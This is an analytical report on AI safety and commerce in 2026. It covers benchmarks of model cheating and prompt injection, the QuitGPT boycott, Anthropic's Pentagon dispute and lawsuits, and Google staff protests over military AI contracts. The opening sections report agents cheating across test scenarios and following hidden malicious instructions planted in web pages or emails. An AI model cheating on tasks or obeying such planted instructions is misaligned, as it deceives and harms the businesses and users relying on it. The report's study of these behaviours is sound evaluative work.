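Kimi's lead is also weak evidence about whether buyers reward security. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that in tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, K3.1 Pro followed hidden malicious instructions 64.7% of the time. An attacker can put such instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads. That rate should matter a great deal to a business that lets an agent handle its correspondence, but an index of capabilities doesn't include it.

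### Can buyers tell the products apart?

Gray Swan's results come from its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of AI models launched in early December 2026. One of its 17 tests measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

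Differences that large should matter to a business. If a company's agents had 1,000 chances to cheat in a day, the best model would cheat 8 times and the worst 628 times at the tracker's rates. Gray Swan's report says the target rate should be very close to zero, because agents get such chances many times a day in ordinary work (TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). Real rates are probably lower than the tracker's, since the scenarios are meant to give models an opportunity to cheat.

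Ratings differ on which model is best. Gray Swan ranks four OpenAI models ahead of Anthropic's. On CheatBench, where lower scores are better, Claude Opus 5.5 came first at 11% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 second at 39%, IT Brew reported, so any OpenAI model in that index scored 39% or worse. The two tests set different tasks and may have covered different model versions. Both place Gemini and Grok at the bottom, with CheatBench scores of 75% and 78%. For now, buyers can use these ratings more confidently to avoid the worst models than to choose the best one.

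A company's name isn't a reliable guide either. Google made the model that cheated most in Gray Swan's tests, but it also made the two that best resisted hidden instructions. Those two, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, followed such instructions 2.3% and 2.5% of the time.

Buyers also need to know who is doing the rating. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, also chairs the committee that can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, and OpenAI came first in the cheating test. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Its partners evidently don't get good marks automatically. It developed 12 of its tests with Nvidia, whose own model did worst at resisting hidden instructions, giving way 94.3% of the time. CheatBench's similar results for Grok and Gemini are also reassuring, but a buyer who sees only OpenAI's score and Kolter's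 two jobs has a fair reason to ask whether the rating is independent.

Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. It is too new to have affected sales, and the earlier evidence is discouraging. According to The New Republic, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported in March 2026 that Claude was one of only two chatbots out of ten that consistently refused to help plan violent attacks, and the only one that tried to talk users out of them. Three months later, Claude was the main assistant for 7% of the users in Zou's survey, against 58% for ChatGPT. Claude's share of coding tasks was 33%, which suggests that people chose it mostly because it was good at writing software. ChatGPT also had a large head start, so the safety results may still have had some effect.

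Claude did better on trust. Among people who ranked both assistants in each pair, 59% placed Claude above ChatGPT and 66% above Gemini. But 76% of Claude's users put it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 41% of people who had only heard of it. Zou concludes that people learn to trust Claude by using it, though she grants that people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it. If she is right, a reputation for safety helps a smaller company keep customers more than it helps attract them.

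Even informed business buyers may decide that a poor rating doesn't matter much. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control cheating. A company might reasonably buy a cheaper model with a worse score and supervise it more closely.

Changes in the use of Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the models at the bottom of Gray Swan's ranking, could show whether buyers use this information. Cheating matters much more when a model works unsupervised as an agent than when it chats with a person. If businesses act on the ratings, the two models should lose agent work over the coming months but keep most of their ordinary chat use. If they lose both equally, the likelier explanation is that a rival has released a better model.

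## What did the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT change?

Surveys and experiments on what customers will pay for found that people mostly wanted to protect themselves. The boycott of ChatGPT in early 2026 tested whether they would also act to protect others. OpenAI had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, and a campaign called QuitGPT urged users to cancel. Within three days, OpenAI renegotiated the deal's limits on domestic surveillance. The boycott probably made that change more urgent, but the new wording addressed objections from critics who had read the contract closely, and the terms on autonomous weapons stayed the same. Meanwhile, the Pentagon, a far more powerful customer, was punishing Anthropic for refusing its terms.

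### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed them more uses than its ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the military used the model, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

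In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. Its later refusal to drop those two got far more attention, but the Pentagon had already won a large concession from a company known for caution.

Amodei had a different reason for each limit. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, he wrote that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law wouldn't have prevented the surveillance he feared. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no person involved, because he thought AI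 wasn't yet reliable enough. He accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary and offered to help with the research.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. He refused on 26 February.

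The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from doing any business with Anthropic.

OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. The day before, Altman had told his staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. Many users thought he had supported a rival in public and then taken its place.

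### What the boycott's numbers mean

The most widely quoted figure came from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower, which found that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February, the day after the deal, to nearly four times the previous day's number. The figure doesn't show what share of users left. If one user in 1,000 removes the app on an ordinary day, for example, about four in 1,000 would have done so that Saturday.

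Some reports made the figure harder to understand by comparing it with a normal rate of 9%, which IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) called the app's average daily churn. The 9% was probably the usual day-to-day change in the number of uninstalls, because if ChatGPT lost 9% of its users every day, more than half would be gone in eight days.

The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows* gives other figures for that weekend, which show more anger than lost business. One-star reviews rose 775% on Saturday and doubled on Sunday, to about 17 times Friday's number. Downloads fell 13% on Saturday and, according to IBTimes UK, another 5% on Sunday. But they had risen 14% on Friday, so Sunday's downloads were only about 6% below Thursday's.

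QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million participants in early March and more than 2.5 million soon afterwards. This total included people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or only shared news of the boycott, according to FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). Even if all of them had been users and had left, ChatGPT would have lost about 0.3% of its 900 million weekly users.

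If all 2.5 million had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year. It planned to spend that much on computing every four or five days in 2026. The real loss must have been much smaller, since most people use ChatGPT for free.

Reporters often valued the Pentagon deal at up to $200 million, a figure that comes from a one-year contract OpenAI won in June 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). At that value, about 830,000 subscribers, a third of everyone QuitGPT counted, would have had to stay away for a year to cost OpenAI as much as the deal could bring in. A boycott of that size is possible, but the campaign's figures don't show that it happened.

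Claude gained users quickly. Its US downloads rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, doubling in two days, and it reached first place in Apple's US App Store. But it had already been climbing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that Claude ranked 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT, and had stayed in the top ten since. The dispute therefore explains Claude's rise within the top ten better than its earlier rise into it. Friday's gain also came mostly before OpenAI had announced its deal, so many of these new users were probably responding to Anthropic's refusal, or just to the news coverage, rather than boycotting OpenAI.

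### Did users stay away?

The best later evidence is Zou's survey, taken three months after the boycott, in which ChatGPT was still the main assistant for about eight times as many people as Claude. There was no matching survey in February to compare it with, so Claude may still have gained a few percentage points.

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by about $28 billion in the three months after the boycott, but the boycott can explain hardly any of this. If every person QuitGPT counted had moved a $20 monthly subscription to Claude, that would have added $600 million, about 2% of the increase. Most of the growth probably came from businesses, which supply most of Anthropic's revenue.

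Investors also seemed unworried. OpenAI raised $122 billion in the month of the boycott, though it had probably agreed much of that beforehand.

Some people left ChatGPT that spring for other reasons. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o, an agreeable model that many subscribers loved, weeks earlier. A few hundred thousand people may still have left for good over the Pentagon deal, but a loss of that size would be too small to show up in any of these figures.

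### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published the important clauses of its contract on 28 February and added new ones on 2 March. The table compares them with Anthropic's position, using OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and Amodei's statement.

| | OpenAI, 28 February | OpenAI, 2 March | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General rule** | All lawful purposes | Unchanged | All lawful purposes, with two exceptions |
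| **Surveillance of Americans** | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with data bought from companies | No mass domestic surveillance |
| **Intelligence agencies such as the NSA** | Allowed within existing law | Excluded without a new agreement | Foreign intelligence work allowed |
| **Autonomous weapons** | AI can't direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | Unchanged | No fully autonomous weapons |

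The surveillance clause improved a good deal. The first version covered only "private information", which would have let the Pentagon use location records or browsing histories bought from data brokers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). The new version covers that data too. It also bans all deliberate domestic surveillance, while Anthropic had objected only to mass surveillance, so on paper OpenAI's limit is wider in one respect.

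The weakness is in the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". If an analyst used the model to search bought phone records for a foreign suspect's contacts, and the search also mapped the movements of thousands of Americans, the Pentagon could say that it never meant to monitor them. The clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so a court might read it as forbidding only what the law already forbids, which Amodei complained was too little.

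The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract relies largely on the Pentagon's own rules, so if no law or policy requires human control in some situation, neither does the clause. OpenAI answers that the contract fixes these rules as they stood when it signed. It says the Pentagon can use its models only through the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. OpenAI also keeps control of its safety filters and has staff with security clearances involved. These protections may matter more than the clause, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and was relying on the Pentagon's word.

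Axios reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed on the new language but not formally signed it. The work is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether either company's limits hold in practice.

### The boycott, the staff and the press

Boycotts rarely work by cutting sales, since many supporters were never customers or quietly go on buying. But managers worry about what regulators, recruits and business partners are reading about them. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005, and found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention. Companies whose reputations had already been slipping were also more vulnerable.

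OpenAI's reaction fits King's account well. Cancelled subscriptions could hardly have affected its revenue by Monday 2 March, when it announced the revision, because people usually pay a month in advance. Altman talked about appearances, writing that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed to announce the deal on the Friday and that it "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". Over the weekend he had tried to answer thousands of questions on X.

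That fits a boycott that worked through publicity, but it fits pressure from staff and reporters just as well. Altman first wrote those words in a post to employees and later shared them publicly. Some OpenAI staff had openly questioned the deal, and others had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position before the deal was announced. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* credits both the staff and the cancellations for the revision.

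The content of OpenAI's changes is better evidence of the boycott's influence than their timing. QuitGPT's website attacked "Trump's killer robot deal", but OpenAI left the weapons clause alone. It did change the terms on commercially bought data, closing a gap that Amodei had described the day before the deal and that critics found in the published text. If the boycott had been the main cause, I would expect some concession on weapons, even a cosmetic one. Critics who read the contract probably determined what changed, and the boycott helped speed up the changes by keeping the story in the news.

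Both sides also gave up little by revising the contract. Altman had told his staff before the deal that OpenAI opposed mass surveillance, so the new clause brought the contract closer to what he had already promised. The Pentagon had just banned one leading supplier and needed OpenAI, the replacement, to stay. Its officials were telling the public that they had never wanted to spy on Americans, and one told Axios that the new language proved it.

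The change didn't end the criticism. The Intercept (2026) thought OpenAI's muddled messages that week had raised more questions about how far it would go along with the government. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* found it perplexing that OpenAI was advertising two limits seemingly identical to those that had caused Anthropic's deal to fail.

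The boycott may have influenced Anthropic more than OpenAI. Some of Anthropic's investors recognised that Amodei couldn't give in without alienating the people who had come to Claude because he refused. Customers who reward a company for a costly decision make that decision harder to reverse. The boycott can't have been the main reason Amodei refused, because he had done so before Claude reached the top of the App Store.

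### When the customer is the government

Like most dissatisfied customers, the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, so losing it would have cost about $100 million a year, or half a percent of the company's annualised revenue at the time.

Hegseth's announcement threatened much more, because it told other companies to stop buying too. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. Anthropic told the court that the full ban would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times what its Pentagon agreement could have paid.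 Unlike QuitGPT, which had to persuade people one at a time, Hegseth could try to order thousands of companies to join his boycott in a single post.

Hegseth had no legal power to do that. The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March covered only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon, as Amodei (2026) explained in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. But a contractor reading Hegseth's post couldn't be sure of this, so dropping Claude was the safest response.

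Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The first, section 3252 of the US military code, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an adversary might use that supplier for sabotage. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the designation under this law and the wider bans on 26 March, and ruled against the government on 27 August. The government had first argued that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during military operations, but it later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could access models already in use. That left the argument that the Pentagon couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press. The day after Hegseth's formal decision, Michael, the Pentagon official handling the negotiations, had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement, which seems inconsistent with suspecting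 the company of sabotage. Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech.

The case under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, went to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. The court refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it two to one on 25 September. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks, and that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law didn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

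I find the dissent more convincing on the facts Lin set out. Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow, and a buyer who knows the limits in advance can choose another product. The majority's worry makes more sense for future models, because Anthropic could train them to refuse tasks without announcing it. But any AI company could do the same, including those the Pentagon still trusts.

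On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by the end of November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the president's side in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can bar contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work, while civilian agencies may buy Claude.

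The punishment didn't make Anthropic give up its two limits. On 20 November, the day after the company's stock-market debut, Michael was still calling it a supply-chain risk on television and complaining that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He described more restrictions than the two in the court's undisputed facts. By then Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than four times its early March level.

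This doesn't prove that a careful company can safely defy the government. Lin's order blocked the widest ban after four weeks, so Anthropic never suffered the losses it had forecast. The government also needed the product. The same article reports that the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, and the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April. A smaller company with a more replaceable product and less money for lawyers might have had to give in.

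It is harder to tell whether the punishment frightened other companies. Groups representing government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the punishment would discourage open debate about risks. OpenAI's experience is some evidence that companies could still disagree with the Pentagon. OpenAI had said publicly that the designation was wrong, yet the Pentagon accepted its tighter surveillance clause three days after punishing Anthropic. But OpenAI had first accepted the principle of "all lawful purposes", and it negotiated the change without accusing the Pentagon of anything.

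The appeals court's ruling could make such negotiations riskier. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) points out that it may let the government use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants to do. OpenAI's ban on domestic surveillance and the safety filters it insists on controlling are restrictions of this kind.

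## Why did Google's staff stop a military contract in 2018 but not in 2026?

Google's staff stopped a military contract in 2018 partly because the company had little to lose by giving in. The contract was small and had less than a year left, and the Pentagon could hire someone else. By 2026 Google's managers wanted military work, and the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing the terms it was offering Google. Layoffs and the closure of internal forums probably also weakened the staff's position, but the evidence for that is weaker.

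### What Google gave up in 2018

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The press revealed the contract the following March. Employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it and enforce a policy that Google would never build "warfare technology", according to Fortune (2018). More than 3,000 had signed by April. By June the total had passed 4,600 and at least 13 people had resigned, Firstpost reported.

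Executives argued that the military was using Google's tools for non-offensive tasks that would save lives. But on 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". She also said that the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Android Authority (2018). Companies rarely admit that a protest changed their plans, so her comments are strong evidence that the staff caused the decision.

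Google gave its staff less than they had asked for. It worked on Maven until the contract ended in March 2019, and The Intercept (2018) reported that Google hadn't promised to refuse other military AI contracts. Its new AI principles ruled out weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", which is narrower than a ban on "warfare technology". If the executives were right that Maven was non-offensive, the principles might have allowed Google to renew it. Google still seems to have lost some business because of the principles, since it dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract later that year.

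The Pentagon continued Maven. Palantir, a defence software company, took over the work, which had been worth a few million dollars to Google and has since grown to $13 billion, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

Google's ban on weapons work lasted less than seven years. In 2024 staff at Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, asked for a review of how military customers used their technology and for a new oversight body. Google took no decisive action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. That year it also fired more than two dozen employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it deleted the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, co-wrote the announcement,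 which cited global competition for leadership in AI, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In late February 2026, Google and OpenAI were negotiating with the Pentagon while it was threatening Anthropic over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. An open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" urged Google and OpenAI to stand together and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Every signatory was a verified employee, and about half gave their names.

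The letter accused the Pentagon of making each company afraid that the other would give in. If Google expects OpenAI to sign, refusing looks pointless, because the Pentagon will get the technology anyway and Google will lose the business. Google can hold out more safely if it expects OpenAI to refuse too, since the Pentagon can't easily blacklist every leading supplier. The letter argued that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", and was meant to share that information.

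The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reported 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), published on 27 February, put the total above 200, and Engadget reported more than 450. By 10 March it was nearly 900, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026).

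The letter's signatures could show what employees thought, but Google and OpenAI each cared more about what the other's executives would do. xAI, whose staff the letter didn't cover, had already joined the Pentagon's classified work that week. OpenAI announced its own deal on the night of 27 February. At least half of the signatures probably came after that, when the two companies could no longer refuse together. The letter was also weaker evidence of staff opinion at OpenAI than at Google, whose employees supplied almost 400 of the first 450 names.

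More than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same two limits on Gemini. Dean had already publicly criticised mass surveillance. On 9 March he and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness. They signed as individuals, so the brief didn't commit Google to anything.

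However, the New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract in 2018, and that the employees' signatures on the brief had added to their concern. The 2018 protest was therefore still affecting Google's business eight years later. But it may also have given Google's managers a reason to accept looser terms, to show that they wouldn't back out again.

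At OpenAI, Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led robotics and hardware work since November 2024, resigned over the company's Pentagon deal. She said surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight, and weapons that kill without human authorisation, deserved more deliberation than they got. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported her departure on 8 March, six days after OpenAI tightened the surveillance clause. OpenAI didn't announce any change to the weapons clause in response.

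### The agreement Google signed

On 27 April more than 580 Google employees, including more than 20 directors and vice-presidents, sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified military work. Google couldn't monitor what happened on classified networks, so the employees argued that refusing was the only way to be sure of avoiding harm (Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’*).

Google signed within a day. The agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini on those networks for "any lawful government purpose". Under its terms, Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful decisions. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not" imposes no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. He also thought the contract obliged Google to remove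 any technical safeguard that interfered with a lawful task, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*.

Here is how the two campaigns compare:

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **What the Pentagon wanted** | Analysis of drone footage | Gemini on classified networks |
| **Value to Google** | A few million dollars | Up to $200 million |
| **Main demand** | Cancel Maven and never build warfare technology | Refuse all classified work |
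| **Signatures** | More than 4,600 after about three months | About 1,000 after one week |
| **Resignations** | At least 13 | At least 3 |
| **Google's response** | Let the contract lapse | Kept the agreement |

The signature counts exaggerate the difference, because the 2018 petition had much longer to collect signatures. The resignations are better evidence that the 2026 campaign was weaker, since the 2026 figure covers almost six months. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, left on 9 June. René Mayrhofer, a director at Google, announced his resignation the same month, saying that management had lost its moral compass (Collins (2026), *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, resigned in October over Google's contracts with both the Pentagon and Israel (Biddle (2026), *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).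 Dean left Google in August, but there is no public evidence that the agreement was the reason.

### Was the money too good to refuse?

The 2026 agreement was worth far more than Maven, but even $200 million is less than 0.1% of the $240 billion of orders that Google's cloud business had yet to fulfil. In February, Google had also withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for drone swarms, after advancing in it. The company blamed a lack of resources, but according to records Bloomberg reviewed, the decision followed an internal ethics review. An in-house committee could evidently still stop a weapons project without thousands of employees signing a protest.

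The prospect of future business better explains the difference. In 2018 Google was a newcomer to military cloud computing. By 2026 it had a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud programme and was supplying Gemini to the department's three million staff for unclassified work. Its managers had also seen Maven grow after they gave it up.

Timing also mattered. In 2018, Greene could reassure staff by letting a contract run out, and she pointed out that Google had always described it as an 18-month job. The 2026 campaigners were asking Google to turn down an agreement it was about to sign, and a day later they would have had to ask it to break a signed agreement.

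### Rivals and the threat of punishment

Google could tell its staff that refusing would achieve nothing, because OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to "all lawful purposes", and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms around the same time. This only partly explains the difference from 2018, when other companies were also willing to take over Maven. It also doesn't explain why Google's terms were so loose. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence, though OpenAI has published only part of its contract. If Google was just following the industry, it could have asked for the terms OpenAI got.

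In 2018, a company that refused military work lost the contract, but the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 showed that it could also lose customers who had nothing to do with defence. Google had far more of those customers than Anthropic. However, Google never said publicly that it felt threatened, and the threat was weaker in April than in February because a judge had blocked the widest ban. Google had also been moving back towards military work for years, and had dropped its weapons pledge a year before the dispute.

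What Google's managers wanted probably mattered most. After the protest, Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

### Had the staff lost their bargaining power?

Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened technology workers. A former employee who had resigned over Maven added that companies wanted to move money into AI and thought it might replace engineers. Workers who expect trouble finding another job are less likely to threaten to quit, and managers are less likely to believe them if they do.

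That explanation seems plausible for Google as a whole but weaker for DeepMind, whose researchers led much of the protest. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a newsletter sympathetic to the staff, reports that DeepMind hasn't had layoffs in years and that its personnel department worries about losing people. Few of these researchers left, and for those who stayed, money, attachment to their work or hope of changing Google from inside could matter as much as the job market.

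Fear of Google itself is easier to document. About a third of the people who signed the April letter asked to remain anonymous because they feared retaliation, and the Nimbus dismissals gave them good reason. The same fear may be common at other companies. In November 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees anonymously signed a letter criticising the company's AI plans (Paoli (2025), in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*).

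Google also made organising harder. The former employee told Nolan that Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. Staff still collected about 600 signatures before the agreement was public, and Turner could criticise Hassabis in an internal DeepMind channel. The closures probably hindered organising most outside the AI teams, where people had fewer ways to hear about the campaign. One DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the agreement or even the letter.

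Google never announced the agreement to its staff. The closest it came was a note in an internal newsletter from Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, which supported an emerging consensus on "lawful use of AI" but didn't mention a contract. But Google had kept quiet about Maven too, and staff found out six months after it signed. In 2026 they had known about the negotiations since February. Senior managers had repeatedly assured them that Google wouldn't give in, according to a DeepMind researcher quoted by Transformer. That probably weakened the opposition more than the secrecy did, because people have little reason to risk their jobs over something their bosses promise won't happen.

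After Google dropped its weapons pledge, staff could no longer argue that it was breaking its own rules. That change alone can't explain the different outcomes. Google had no such pledge when staff opposed Maven in 2018, and it still had one when it ignored the letter from DeepMind staff in 2024.

Asking for too much does not seem to be why the campaigners lost, either. Their demand that Google refuse all classified work went further than the position of Anthropic, which had supplied the military subject to two limits. But Turner also tried a more moderate approach, sending Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract wording and ways to oversee how the AI was used. Turner recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never gave him an answer. Turner thinks Dean could have stopped the agreement by threatening to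 leave. Google might have given way, because Dean helped lead the Gemini project, but nobody outside the company knows whether he made such a threat.

OpenAI's staff faced the same Pentagon and much the same job market as Google's in 2026, yet OpenAI changed its contract within three days. OpenAI had faced a boycott and a week of hostile headlines, and critics found that the contract lacked limits its chief executive had just promised. Google's agreement came two months later and attracted less attention. One Google researcher suspected that the company was hoping people had moved on. Public embarrassment seems to explain some of the difference between the two companies in 2026, and perhaps some of the difference between Google in 2018 and in 2026.

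### Should the staff have had a veto?

There are good arguments for Google's decision. Voters choose the government that commands the armed forces, and legislators decide which kinds of surveillance are legal, so a company that forbids a lawful use puts its own judgement above theirs. Altman similarly said in March that it is "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike whoever is in power.

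This argument is stronger against a supplier that tries to control military operations than against one that decides not to sell. The Pentagon kept its authority over defence when Google left Maven. As Amodei had pointed out during Anthropic's dispute, a promise to stay within the law would still permit some of the surveillance that the staff feared.

Google also says it shares its employees' aims. A spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company supported a consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to traeai. Staff objected that the contract didn't require the Pentagon to follow that consensus.

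Another objection is that employees shouldn't set company policy. The 1,000 people who signed were a small minority of Google's staff, and some of their colleagues may have been glad to work on defence. Employees also don't always push for caution. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used their power to bring back a chief executive whose board didn't trust him. Employees who could veto military contracts might also use that power against a safety rule.

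The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan was mostly worried about later models. He said that current ones are too large and slow to run on a drone, but that once companies are used to supplying general-purpose AI with few conditions, it will be hard to tighten the terms for more capable systems. Refusing would therefore have had some value even if the Pentagon had bought the same service from OpenAI.

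### What Google has conceded since

In May DeepMind staff in London tried to gain formal bargaining power through a union. They wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries, restore the weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. The Communication Workers Union said that 98% of its members at DeepMind who voted had backed the bid. As Nolan (2026) pointed out in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, this figure doesn't measure opinion across the laboratory, because other employees had no vote.

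Google declined to recognise the unions but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks failed, and on 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied for a legally binding ballot to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that settles such disputes. Staff felt that the company had treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout.

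By early December Google hadn't publicly changed the Pentagon agreement or met any of the four demands. It had let another union, Prospect, into its British offices to talk to staff, but said it did so to comply with a law that took effect on 30 October (ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*).

The clearest concession concerns employees' freedom to criticise the company, not military work. When Liguori resigned, she published DeepMind's employment contract for researchers, which banned them for life from criticising the company. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind is now looking to amend that clause for existing contracts as well. If it does, people who leave will be freer to explain why, and managers and the public will learn more from their resignations.

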